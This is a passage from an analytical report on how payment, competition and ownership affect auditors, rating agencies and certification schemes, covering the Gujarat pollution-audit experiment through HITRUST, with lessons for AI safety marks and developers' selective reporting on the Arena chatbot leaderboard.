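Late in the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants that had stayed under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution under both systems. The table shows how many readings of airborne particles fell just under the legal limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it.

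| Readings just under the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' rechecks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the particle limit, but 59 percent of the readings from rechecks exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limits. The new arrangement reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants that had not hired them. Honest auditors volunteering for the new system therefore can't explain the improvement.

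The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The way the regulator enforced the limits probably explains this pattern, since it seldom closed a plant that was slightly over a limit but took its harshest measures in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

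The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty, because it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when a few extreme readings are given less weight. It also depended on a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. Similarly, an accurate report on an AI agent would change its developer's behaviour only if buyers, insurers or authorities acted on it.

### Which part of the reform to credit

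Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of who pays. They argue that the changes depended on one another to work. If a central fund paid but plants still chose their auditors, plants would choose lenient ones. If auditors earned more but nobody rechecked their work, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers.

Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. When it began in 2010, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the rest, interrupting a decline. The researchers did not randomise this change, so something else that happened at the same time might explain the jump. The bonus also looks too small to have worked alone. The best-paid auditors earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than the worst-paid, but collecting and analysing the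 samples cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, so an auditor that cared only about the bonus would still have skipped them. Fear of losing future assignments or the licence presumably provided the rest of the incentive, and that fear depended on the rechecks.

Rechecking a fifth of readings is enough to catch most auditors that cheat regularly. If each false report has a 20 percent chance of being rechecked, an auditor that files ten of them has an 89 percent chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

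The whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively put the benefit at $7,300. They also point out that two years is a short time, and the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

The owner of a dominant AI safety mark could copy much of this by assigning auditors to developers at random, paying the auditors a flat fee and having another laboratory repeat a fifth of the tests. It could impose such rules more easily than a certifier with many rivals, because developers that disliked them would have no real alternative. Central payment would make the auditors independent of the developers they audit, but the owner would still depend on developers' fees and want them to renew. The researchers who ran the fund in Gujarat had no financial interest in whether a plant passed.

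### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They originally sold ratings to investors, then began charging issuers, the companies that borrow by selling bonds. Becker and Milbourn (2011) note in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which let investors share ratings without paying.

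Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974, so for four years the two largest agencies rated many of the same bonds under different payment systems. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark for S&P's, in a sample of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. When S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The average rise was about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up one category. According to Jiang and colleagues, the higher ratings lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees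 or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if payment was the cause.

Comparing ratings of the same bond rules out the possibility that bonds became safer, but it doesn't show which agency was right before 1974, because S&P may have been too harsh. An issuer that pays for its rating also has more contact with the agency and may give it private information. Some evidence suggests that agencies got relatively better at predicting default after they began charging issuers. The episode is therefore good evidence that payment shifts ratings in the payer's favour, but weaker evidence that it makes them less accurate. The Gujarat experiment is more convincing on accuracy because the colleges measured the pollution itself.

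Charging the users of a rating instead can create a different conflict. In a draft paper, *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher interest. Banks and insurers need less capital in reserve if the bonds they hold have good ratings, so an investor that wants a risky, high-interest bond may also want a flattering rating for it. Similarly, a retailer whose insurer insisted on certified AI agents could want a lenient certifier if it had already decided to buy the cheapest agent.

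Who owns the certifier seems to matter as well as who pays it. Moody's sold shares to the public in 2000, and between 2001 and 2010 two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5 percent of it. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P to companies in which these two investors also held important stakes. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment.

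When private investors own a safety mark, a venture fund might hold shares in both the mark and an AI developer. If the developer's agent passed certification, the fund could gain far more from the developer's sales than from the certification fee. Rules about who may pay the certifier would not remove this incentive to pass the agent.

### Factory audits for large brands

Large brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for violations of codes of conduct on matters such as working conditions. The brand pays for some audits and the supplier pays for others. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied what makes auditors report more or fewer violations. A later summary of the work (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) gives the sample as nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide.

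Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited that supplier before, had less experience or training, or was all male. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), an earlier account of the research, adds that training in auditing made a difference but a higher academic qualification did not.

Nobody rechecked these factories to count the violations that auditors had missed, and payers were not assigned at random. Brands might choose to pay for audits at the factories they trust least, which would have more violations whoever paid. A shorter list of violations on a second visit could also mean that the supplier had fixed its problems. Statistical adjustments can reduce these difficulties but not remove them, so this study is weaker evidence about the effect of who pays than the Gujarat experiment.

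Its findings on training are more useful for AI, because few people have much practice auditing AI agents. An auditor with no reason to be lenient can still miss a great deal through inexperience, and paying auditors differently would not fix that.

Short and Toffel, in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, review research on auditors of company accounts, government programmes and supply chains. They report that auditors tend to be more lenient when they have known a client for a long time, when the client might buy other services, and when they face more competition. The finding about other services counts against Strausz's suggestion that consulting income helps keep an auditor honest, since the client can take that income away. AIUC also has more than one kind of income to lose if it refuses to certify a client.

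### The growth of a third rating agency

Moody's and S&P dominated American bond ratings until Fitch, a much smaller agency, began to expand. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the first and second halves of 1995–2006, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate but only from 12 to 15 percent in air, sea and road transport. Becker and Milbourn used these differences between industries to study how Moody's and S&P responded to competition.

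They found that the two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had gained more market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points larger, company ratings were higher, as if about one company in five had been upgraded one step, such as from A− to A. The figure fell to one in nine when the researchers compared each company only with itself over time. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17.

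Ratings also became less informative about which companies would default. In one calculation, where Fitch's share was low, companies rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated "investment grade," the safer category. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

This is hard to explain by issuers shopping around for the best rating, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every publicly issued corporate bond in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay. Becker and Milbourn think the more likely reason is that competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, much as in Strausz's model.

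Fitch did not choose its industries at random, though, and might have grown fastest where companies were harder to judge. Becker and Milbourn checked this and found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, so difficulty probably does not explain their result. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled further for differences between industries and did not find that competition from Fitch inflated ratings, so the original result should count as suggestive.

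The effect of competition may also depend on who the newcomer is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines government debt ratings from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after another agency, DBRS, gained share. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

### Emissions tests in New York

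New York State requires emissions tests for cars, and private garages do the testing. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could attract drivers by passing their cars but not by charging less. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the following year, and a regular customer might spend more than $2,000 a year on servicing and repairs.

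The researchers counted the rival testing facilities within 0.2 miles of each facility, and controlled for the neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage. The average facility had 1.6 such rivals and passed 93 percent of cars.

| Cars or garages | Change in pass rate for each extra rival, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All tests | +0.09 |
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About 0 |
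| Luxury cars | About 0 |
| Garages in their first year of testing | +0.29 |

The difference between older and newer cars is the best clue that garages were cheating. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but the computer must then repeat a series of checks while someone drives the car. The rules let cars from before 2001 take the test with two checks unfinished, and newer cars with only one. Erasing the codes therefore worked more often on older cars, and it was the older cars that garages with more rivals passed more often.

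Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of rivals nearby. Owners of luxury cars were less likely than other drivers to switch garages, which may be why competition made no difference to those cars' results.

New garages were stricter than established ones when they had no rivals nearby, but their pass rates rose faster with each additional rival. The researchers estimated that new garages became more lenient than established ones once there were five rivals nearby. New AI certifiers might respond to competition in the same way if they had to win clients quickly and could not do so by charging less.

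Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove competition caused the difference, because garages choose where to open. The comparisons with older cars and fleet facilities make other explanations less likely. The effect is fairly small. They estimate that competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over four years, or about one for every 50 cars that failed. Among garages that never had a rival within 0.2 miles, 9.6 percent were in the most lenient tenth of garages in the state, compared with 10.4 percent of the others.

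Other researchers, studying older tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Much of this fraud would likely have continued even without a nearby competitor. But drivers can travel further than 0.2 miles, so few of these garages were true monopolies, and the study probably understates the effect of competition.

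### Whether a sole AI mark would be stricter

These studies support the view that certifiers inflate results when they are paid by the party they judge. They also suggest, more tentatively, that competition among certifiers can make this worse. With a single dominant AI mark, developers that expected to fail could not turn to a rival mark, but the payment problem would remain unless the owner or somebody else changed who chose and paid the testers.

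There is little evidence on how a true monopolist behaves. Becker and Milbourn mostly observed a move from two large rating agencies to three. They mention research on insurance company ratings, where S&P's entry as a second rater, competing with the established A.M. Best, improved the information in the ratings. In New York, by contrast, a garage's first nearby rival seems to have increased leniency about three times as much as the average rival did. A second AI certifier could therefore improve certification or make it worse.

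A single mark can also have many competing certifiers. In New York, thousands of garages applied the same rules and still competed by being lenient. AIUC-1 has a milder version of this structure, because developers choose their auditor but not who runs the test attacks. The New York evidence suggests that as AIUC approves more auditors, some will be tempted to read clients' documents less carefully. AIUC could limit this by assigning auditors itself or rechecking a sample of their reports.

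Another difference is that New York drivers and Gujarat factories had to be tested, though about three in ten of the Gujarat plants filed no audit report in a given year despite the risk of closure. AIUC-1 is voluntary, so AIUC can lose a developer that dislikes the requirements even if no other certifier exists. Dominance would reduce that risk and make it easier for AIUC to fail a client, but it would also give AIUC less reason to look strict.

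None of these studies tests what happens when a certifier can also rewrite the standard. Gujarat's auditors could not raise the legal limit for particles, and New York's garages could not change the number of unfinished checks a car was allowed. They had to lie to please a client, and researchers could catch them by measuring again. If Gujarat's auditors had owned the limit and doubled it, many of their false reports of compliance would have become true without any factory getting cleaner, and a recheck would have found nothing wrong.

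Rating agencies control their own scales and can profit from changing them. In 2010 Moody's and Fitch moved American municipal bonds onto the scale they used for other bonds, which raised many ratings. The change was defensible because cities and states had defaulted much less often than companies with the same grade. It lowered borrowing costs for the agencies' clients and brought the agencies larger fees and a bigger market share. Outsiders could judge whether the new ratings were reasonable because they had decades of default records. If the owner of an AI safety standard relaxed a requirement and gave an equally plausible reason, nobody would yet have comparable records of harm to check it against.

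## Whether certified firms and products are safer

There is no outcome data yet for AI marks, but researchers in other fields have compared how often certified and uncertified organisations cause harm. These comparisons are easy to misread because organisations choose whether to apply. Certification can make organisations safer by getting them to fix faults (a treatment effect), but it can also attract applicants that were already safer or more dangerous than the rest (a selection effect).

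### How selection can imitate improvement

Certified firms can have fewer incidents than uncertified ones even if certification doesn't make anyone safer, because careful firms find it easier to get certified. Suppose there are 1,000 makers of AI agents. Half are careful and have two harmful incidents a year each, and half are careless and have ten. If 400 of the careful makers and 100 of the careless ones get a certificate that changes nothing, certified makers average 3.6 incidents a year and uncertified makers average 8.4. The certificate would then seem to cut incidents by 57 percent.

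Selection can also make a useful certificate look harmful. If the certificate cuts every holder's incidents by a quarter, but buyers demand it mostly from makers they distrust, its holders might be 400 careless makers and 100 careful ones. Certified makers would then average 6.3 incidents, compared with 3.6 for the others.

A retailer choosing an agent could sensibly rely on the first certificate, since certified makers are safer on average, whatever the reason. But a government would not improve safety by making that certificate compulsory.

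### A privacy seal that attracted worse websites

Livingston (2006), in *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo?*, reported that TRUSTe was then a nonprofit that sold privacy seals to websites. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked its members against about half a million popular websites. His data came from SiteAdvisor, a company he served as an advisory board member. SiteAdvisor's software gave a fresh email address to each web form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

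Of the 924 TRUSTe members in the sample, 50 (5.4 percent) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without the seal. An untrustworthy site was 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to hold the seal. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with forms and downloads, which can fail in more ways than simple sites. He repeated the finding in the journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011).

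One certified company, Direct Revenue, made advertising software known to install itself without users' consent. Another, Maxmoolah, promised "free" gifts, and an email address given to it received 485 emails a week.

Much of this broke no TRUSTe rule, because the seal covered privacy policies and did not limit spyware or the volume of email. Edelman therefore measured sites against what users probably thought the seal meant, and did not test whether TRUSTe applied its own standard honestly. TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12 percent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. This is compatible with Edelman's numbers, because the seal may have improved each member a little while attracting so many bad sites that members were still worse than average.

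TRUSTe checked sites lightly, relying mainly on their own assessments. Edelman cites a record of only two revoked certificates in ten years. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

Edelman argues that firms keep paying for such a seal because some users learn slowly, so later members benefit from the reputation of early ones. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies that preferred a private seal to regulation. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 percent of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman judged past members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. An AI mark whose first clients are well known could keep a good reputation for years in the same way.

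BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants more closely. They had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites failed, which Edelman credits to the closer checks. But the difference is small enough that chance could explain it. Among sites with forms or downloads, his estimate was unfavourable to BBBOnLine, though that could also be chance. The bureau later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

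### Private accreditation and state inspection of hospitals

American hospitals can choose a private accreditor or have a state agency inspect them. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared the two groups using the records of 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over. Of the 4,400 hospitals, 3,337 had private accreditation and state agencies inspected the other 1,063. The largest accreditor, a nonprofit called the Joint Commission, accredited 2,847.

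Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2 percent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 percent at state-inspected ones, according to Healthcare Dive. This difference was not statistically significant. For six kinds of surgery, the death rate was 2.4 percent in both groups. Lam and colleagues found fewer readmissions for the medical conditions at accredited hospitals, but patients rated their experience slightly better at state-inspected ones. Commins (2018) reported in *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* that hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission also did no better than those accredited by lesser-known organizations.

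Pellegrini (2019), a surgeon, objected that the two groups were too different to compare. About 93 percent of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, while 66 percent of the Joint Commission's hospitals had more. He thought this biased the study against accreditation. Large hospitals may well receive sicker patients, and billing records capture only part of how sick a patient is. But Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, told reporters that accredited hospitals tend to be big and wealthy and that people expect such hospitals to do better (Advisory Board, 2018). These two selection effects work in opposite directions, and the study can't show which is stronger.

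The comparison group also had inspections, so the study provides little evidence on whether inspection itself helps. It provides stronger evidence on whether a private accreditor gets better results than a public one, and it suggests little difference.

The choice between private accreditors also seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with hospitals accredited by DNV, a Norwegian certification company, on 24 outcomes. Only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, in the Joint Commission's favour. Even if the two groups were identical and the outcomes independent, there would be a 71 percent chance of at least one significant difference at the 5 percent level (1 − 0.95²⁴).

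Other research is more favourable to accreditation. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021) reviewed 24 studies of patients' outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five reported no benefit, and none reported overall harm. However, several of the studies that linked accreditation to lower mortality compared hospitals that complied closely with a standard to hospitals that did not. A well-run hospital would probably comply more closely and keep more patients alive even if the standard had no effect.

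### Injuries before and after certification

Following the same workplaces over time can remove much of the selection problem. BSI published OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace health and safety, in 1999, and certifiers from 15 countries helped write it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required procedures but set no limit on actual harm.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined large certifiers' records with official American injury data from 1995 to 2016. Certified workplaces had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones even before certification, which is a selection effect. To separate this from any improvement after certification, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed. For example, if injuries fell from 10 a year to 7.2 at a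 certified factory but only from 10 to 9 at its match, the estimated effect of certification would be the difference between 9 and 7.2, a reduction of 20 percent.

The study estimated that certified workplaces had 20 percent fewer injuries and illnesses overall, and 24 percent fewer cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work. This is the best evidence among these studies that a certificate for procedures can make its holders safer. It is not conclusive, although BSI, which sells such certification, called it that. BSI puts the number of certified workplaces in the analysis at roughly 300, and a factory might apply in the same year that it hires a better safety manager or replaces old machines. Employers also report their own injuries, and a manager who wants to keep the certificate might report fewer.

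*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a survey of 5,147 Spanish firms, 1,898 of them certified, but did not match certified firms with similar uncertified ones.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Certified firms had almost 13 times as many fatal accidents as uncertified firms, and this was the only statistically significant difference. The certificate is very unlikely to have caused those deaths. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found that firms in more dangerous industries were more likely to be certified.

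The Spanish and American results can both be right, because builders may seek certification more often than accountants, while the safest builders seek it more often than other builders. AI certification could show the same pattern if makers of agents that handle payments needed a certificate and makers of writing assistants did not. Insurers that compared certified and uncertified products without separating payment agents from writing assistants would then underestimate how well a certificate identifies safer products.

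### Fish stocks and logo royalties

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), a nonprofit that Unilever and the conservation group WWF founded in 1997, owns the best-known standard for sustainable fishing. A fishery chooses and pays its own certifier, as Gujarat's factories did with their pollution auditors. After certification, the MSC collects royalties and licence fees from companies that put its logo on fish. These payments made up £21 million of its £26 million income in 2019. *Small is beautiful, but large is certified* (Le Manach, Jacquet and colleagues, 2020) reports that royalties start at 0.5 percent of wholesale value.

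Large fisheries are therefore worth far more to the MSC than small ones. The Alaska pollock fisheries catch about 1.5 million tonnes a year, while one certified Spanish octopus fishery catches about 40 tonnes. Even if octopus sold for ten times as much per tonne, pollock would bring in 3,750 times as much in royalties, assuming that both catches were sold entirely under the logo and at the same royalty rate.

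Le Manach and colleagues compared 399 photographs in the MSC's reports and on Facebook with the fisheries it had certified. Small vessels appeared in 49 percent of the photographs but landed only 7 percent of the certified catch. The researchers suggested that the MSC was trying to make its image greener.

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) replied in *Conclusions presented in the Plos One paper … are wholly untrue* that the researchers had looked at only one of its 18 Facebook accounts, that small boats far outnumber large ones, and that size alone does not determine whether fishing is sustainable. The journal later published a *Correction* (Le Manach, Jacquet and colleagues, 2021), which disclosed that two of the researchers belonged to BLOOM, a group that campaigns against the MSC's practices, and stated that the photographs could not reveal the MSC's motives. An editorial board member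 had no concerns about the study's design or analysis.

*Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers* (Gutiérrez, Valencia and colleagues, 2012) compared 45 certified fish stocks with 179 uncertified ones. About 74 percent of certified fisheries had more fish than the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, compared with 44 percent of the others. Certified stocks had also grown by 46 percent in ten years, compared with 9 percent for the rest. The lead author worked for the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which owns the label.

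Selection probably explains much of this difference, because a fishery must show that its stock is healthy to pass. The study also compared certified fisheries with those that dropped out after a confidential preliminary assessment. Certified fisheries fished at 67 percent of the rate that gives the largest sustainable catch, and dropouts at 92 percent. This comparison excludes fisheries with no interest in the label, but many dropouts presumably left because they expected to fail. The label therefore appears to give shoppers accurate information about fish stocks, which is useful even if certification changed few fisheries.

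It also excludes some applicants despite the royalties. By the end of 2017, 210 fisheries held a certificate, 44 had failed their first assessment, and 76 had lost or given up one. Critics still consider the certifiers lenient. Between 1997 and 2012, opponents filed 32 formal objections and won two, which could mean that most objections were weak or that the process favoured fisheries.

### HITRUST's breach figures

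HITRUST, an American company that certifies information security, does more of the work itself. Outside assessors check clients, but HITRUST writes the requirements, reviews every assessment and issues every certificate. Its cheapest certificate has 43 requirements, and its most demanding one averages 387. HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026) states that 99.62 percent of certified environments (the computer systems a certificate covers) reported no breach in 2025, up from 99.36 percent in 2022. HITRUST contrasts this with surveys in which 40 percent or more of organisations had suffered a breach, and describes its results as "statistically proven".

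The surveys and HITRUST measure different things. A British survey counts attacks as well as breaches. At least two of the others, as HITRUST describes them, count companies that have ever had a breach. The surveys also cover whole companies, while HITRUST counts breaches only in the certified environment. If a company ran ten independent systems, each with a 2 percent chance of a breach in a year, its chance of at least one breach that year would be about 18 percent. Comparing one certified system with the whole company would then make certification seem to cut the risk by almost nine tenths, even if it had no effect.

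HITRUST learns of breaches in three ways. Clients have to report them under their contracts, assessors ask about them a year into the two-year certificate, and HITRUST watches public sources. The first two depend heavily on the client, which might lose business by admitting a breach. The client may also not know about the breach yet. HITRUST cites an average of 279 days to identify a breach in healthcare, so a breach that began in the second half of 2025 would often have been found only in 2026.

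HITRUST also found that none of the 50 largest healthcare breaches on a federal register in 2025 happened in a certified environment. The strength of this evidence depends on what share of healthcare systems HITRUST certifies. Suppose certification did nothing. If certified environments made up 1 percent of the systems at risk, there would still be a 61 percent chance of finding none among 50 breaches. At 10 percent, the chance would be about half a percent.

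An independent test would need a list of every environment HITRUST had certified, including those whose certificates had lapsed, with each one's certification dates and exact boundaries. Outsiders could then match the list against breach notices. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) counted 1,969 separate breaches in official filings from the first half of 2026. The filings would omit breaches that companies never noticed or had no duty to report, but this would affect certified and uncertified companies alike unless certified companies were better at noticing breaches.

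The researchers would also need a comparison group of companies in the same industry, of similar size and with similar data. Companies that applied but narrowly failed would be especially useful, because they wanted the certificate and were nearly good enough to get it. Data from before and after certification would help too, as with workplace injuries. If the comparison companies had a 2 percent chance of a breach each year, a standard calculation suggests that detecting a reduction by half would take about 2,300 companies in each group for one year. Detecting a reduction by a fifth would take more than 17,000. HITRUST's comparison implies a reduction of about 99 percent, which researchers could easily confirm with a much smaller sample.

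A standard's owner can take part in research on whether certified firms are safer without keeping the data private. Joint Commission staff wrote most of *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011), but they relied largely on public Medicare data that critics could reanalyse.

HITRUST also sells an AI Security Certification, which adds as many as 44 requirements for AI systems that a company has deployed. TechIntelPro reports that it covers more than 97 percent of the techniques that attackers were seen using against AI in early 2026. A technique counts as covered if any requirement addresses it. For example, a rule that staff must review an agent's permissions would count as covering an attack that misuses those permissions, even if staff missed the attack.

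### Ownership, income and visible failures

| Mark | Owner | Main income from the mark | Who can see failures | Certified compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | Nonprofit in 2006 | Fees from websites | Users, but they can seldom trace spam to one site | Worse |
| Joint Commission | Nonprofit | Fees from hospitals | Medicare, which records deaths and readmissions | About the same as state-inspected hospitals |
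| OHSAS 18001 | BSI, a national standards body | Certification and sales of the text | Employers, which report injuries to government | Better after certification in the US, mixed in Spain |
| MSC | Nonprofit | Royalties on labelled fish | Scientists who estimate fish stocks | Better, largely through selection |
| HITRUST | Private company | Fees from clients | Companies that discover a breach | No fair comparison |

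These results don't show whether private ownership makes a mark better or worse, because the table has no independent results for the only private company in it. Nonprofit ownership doesn't guarantee quality, since TRUSTe was a nonprofit when its members did worse than other websites.

The source of each scheme's income doesn't explain the differences well either. In every scheme, most of the money comes from the assessed organisations or the companies that sell their products, yet the results range from clearly worse to somewhat better. This arrangement creates pressure to be lenient, as the experiments on auditors' pay showed, but the pressure evidently doesn't make every mark funded this way useless.

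The visibility of failure fits the results somewhat better. Certified organisations did worst under TRUSTe, where users could rarely trace harm to its source, and generally did as well or better where outsiders kept records of harm. But TRUSTe also had the lightest checks, so the table can't separate the two explanations, and it covers too few schemes to establish a rule.

If visibility matters, a single AI mark would probably work better against wrong refunds than against data leaks, because a shop will notice a wrong refund but customers can rarely trace a leak to its source.

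## Company-owned AI benchmarks

No company-owned AI safety mark is dominant yet, but one company owns the dominant measure of AI quality. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers quote benchmark scores when they launch a model, much as manufacturers display certification marks. The best-known benchmark, which ranks chatbots by public vote, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A company called Arena, formerly LMArena, now runs it.

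### How a score comes about

On most benchmarks, a model's score is the share of tasks it completes correctly. The benchmark's owner chooses the tasks, decides which answers count as correct and controls who sees the questions in advance.

On Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then gives each model a strength, π, chosen to fit all the votes as closely as possible. The chance that model A beats model B is

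π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

Arena converts these strengths into points, on a scale where a 20-point lead means winning about 53 of every 100 votes. The method can rank models that have never been compared directly, as long as the votes are a fair sample. But Arena decides how often each model appears and when to retire it, and it sets the rules for which scores become public.

Developers can also tailor a model to the people whose votes determine its ranking. In April 2025, Meta entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head contests and promised to tighten its rules. It also added the version that the public could download, which ranked far lower.

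### Publishing the best of many scores

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million Arena contests and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model under code names and published only the score they liked. In the first three months of 2025, they counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

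The researchers then entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. This is correct, but a developer that publishes only its better score benefits from the noise.

Suppose a developer enters several copies of a model whose true rating is 1,200. Each copy gets about 1,000 votes, so its rating has a margin of error of about ±21 points, as the ratings of Cohere's copies did. The developer publishes only the highest rating.

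| Copies tested | Average published rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 1,217 |
| 27 | 1,222 |
| 50 | 1,225 |

The model is equally good in every row. After its release, the inflation fades as new votes come in. If the 27-copy developer's model receives another 2,000 votes and Arena weights all 3,000 equally, the extra 22 points shrink to about 7. If Arena discarded the pre-release votes, the inflation would disappear immediately.

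Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it falls to zero as votes accumulate. The example would give a similar gain, about 14 points, with 3,000 votes per copy. Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures were inconsistent, with about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores that produced these numbers. Arena's estimate of the gain from noise is therefore more convincing.

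Even 11 points can matter, though. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that only two points separated seventh place from tenth in the ranking for the third week of November 2026. Another 11 points would have moved the seventh-placed model up to third. The site notes that differences within the margin of error count as ties, but a developer can leave this out of its advertisements.

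Real versions of a model also differ by more than noise. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, both serious candidates for release, and the versions scored 1,059 and 1,097. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. That is true if its voters want what other users need, but the version they prefer may not be best for a hospital or a bank.

### Training to the test

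Arena's votes and prompts are also useful for training models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2 percent of the data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received a combined 29.7 percent. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34 percent of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3 percent for a model from Reka, a small developer. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest laboratories often have several of them.

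A developer that serves its own model to Arena sees every prompt the model receives. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to ask Arena for the data and gets only a fifth of it. These prompts help predict later ones, since 7.3 percent of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month.

To estimate the value of Arena's data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on equal amounts of data, each with a different share from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena's users, and on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

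| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against a Meta model on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

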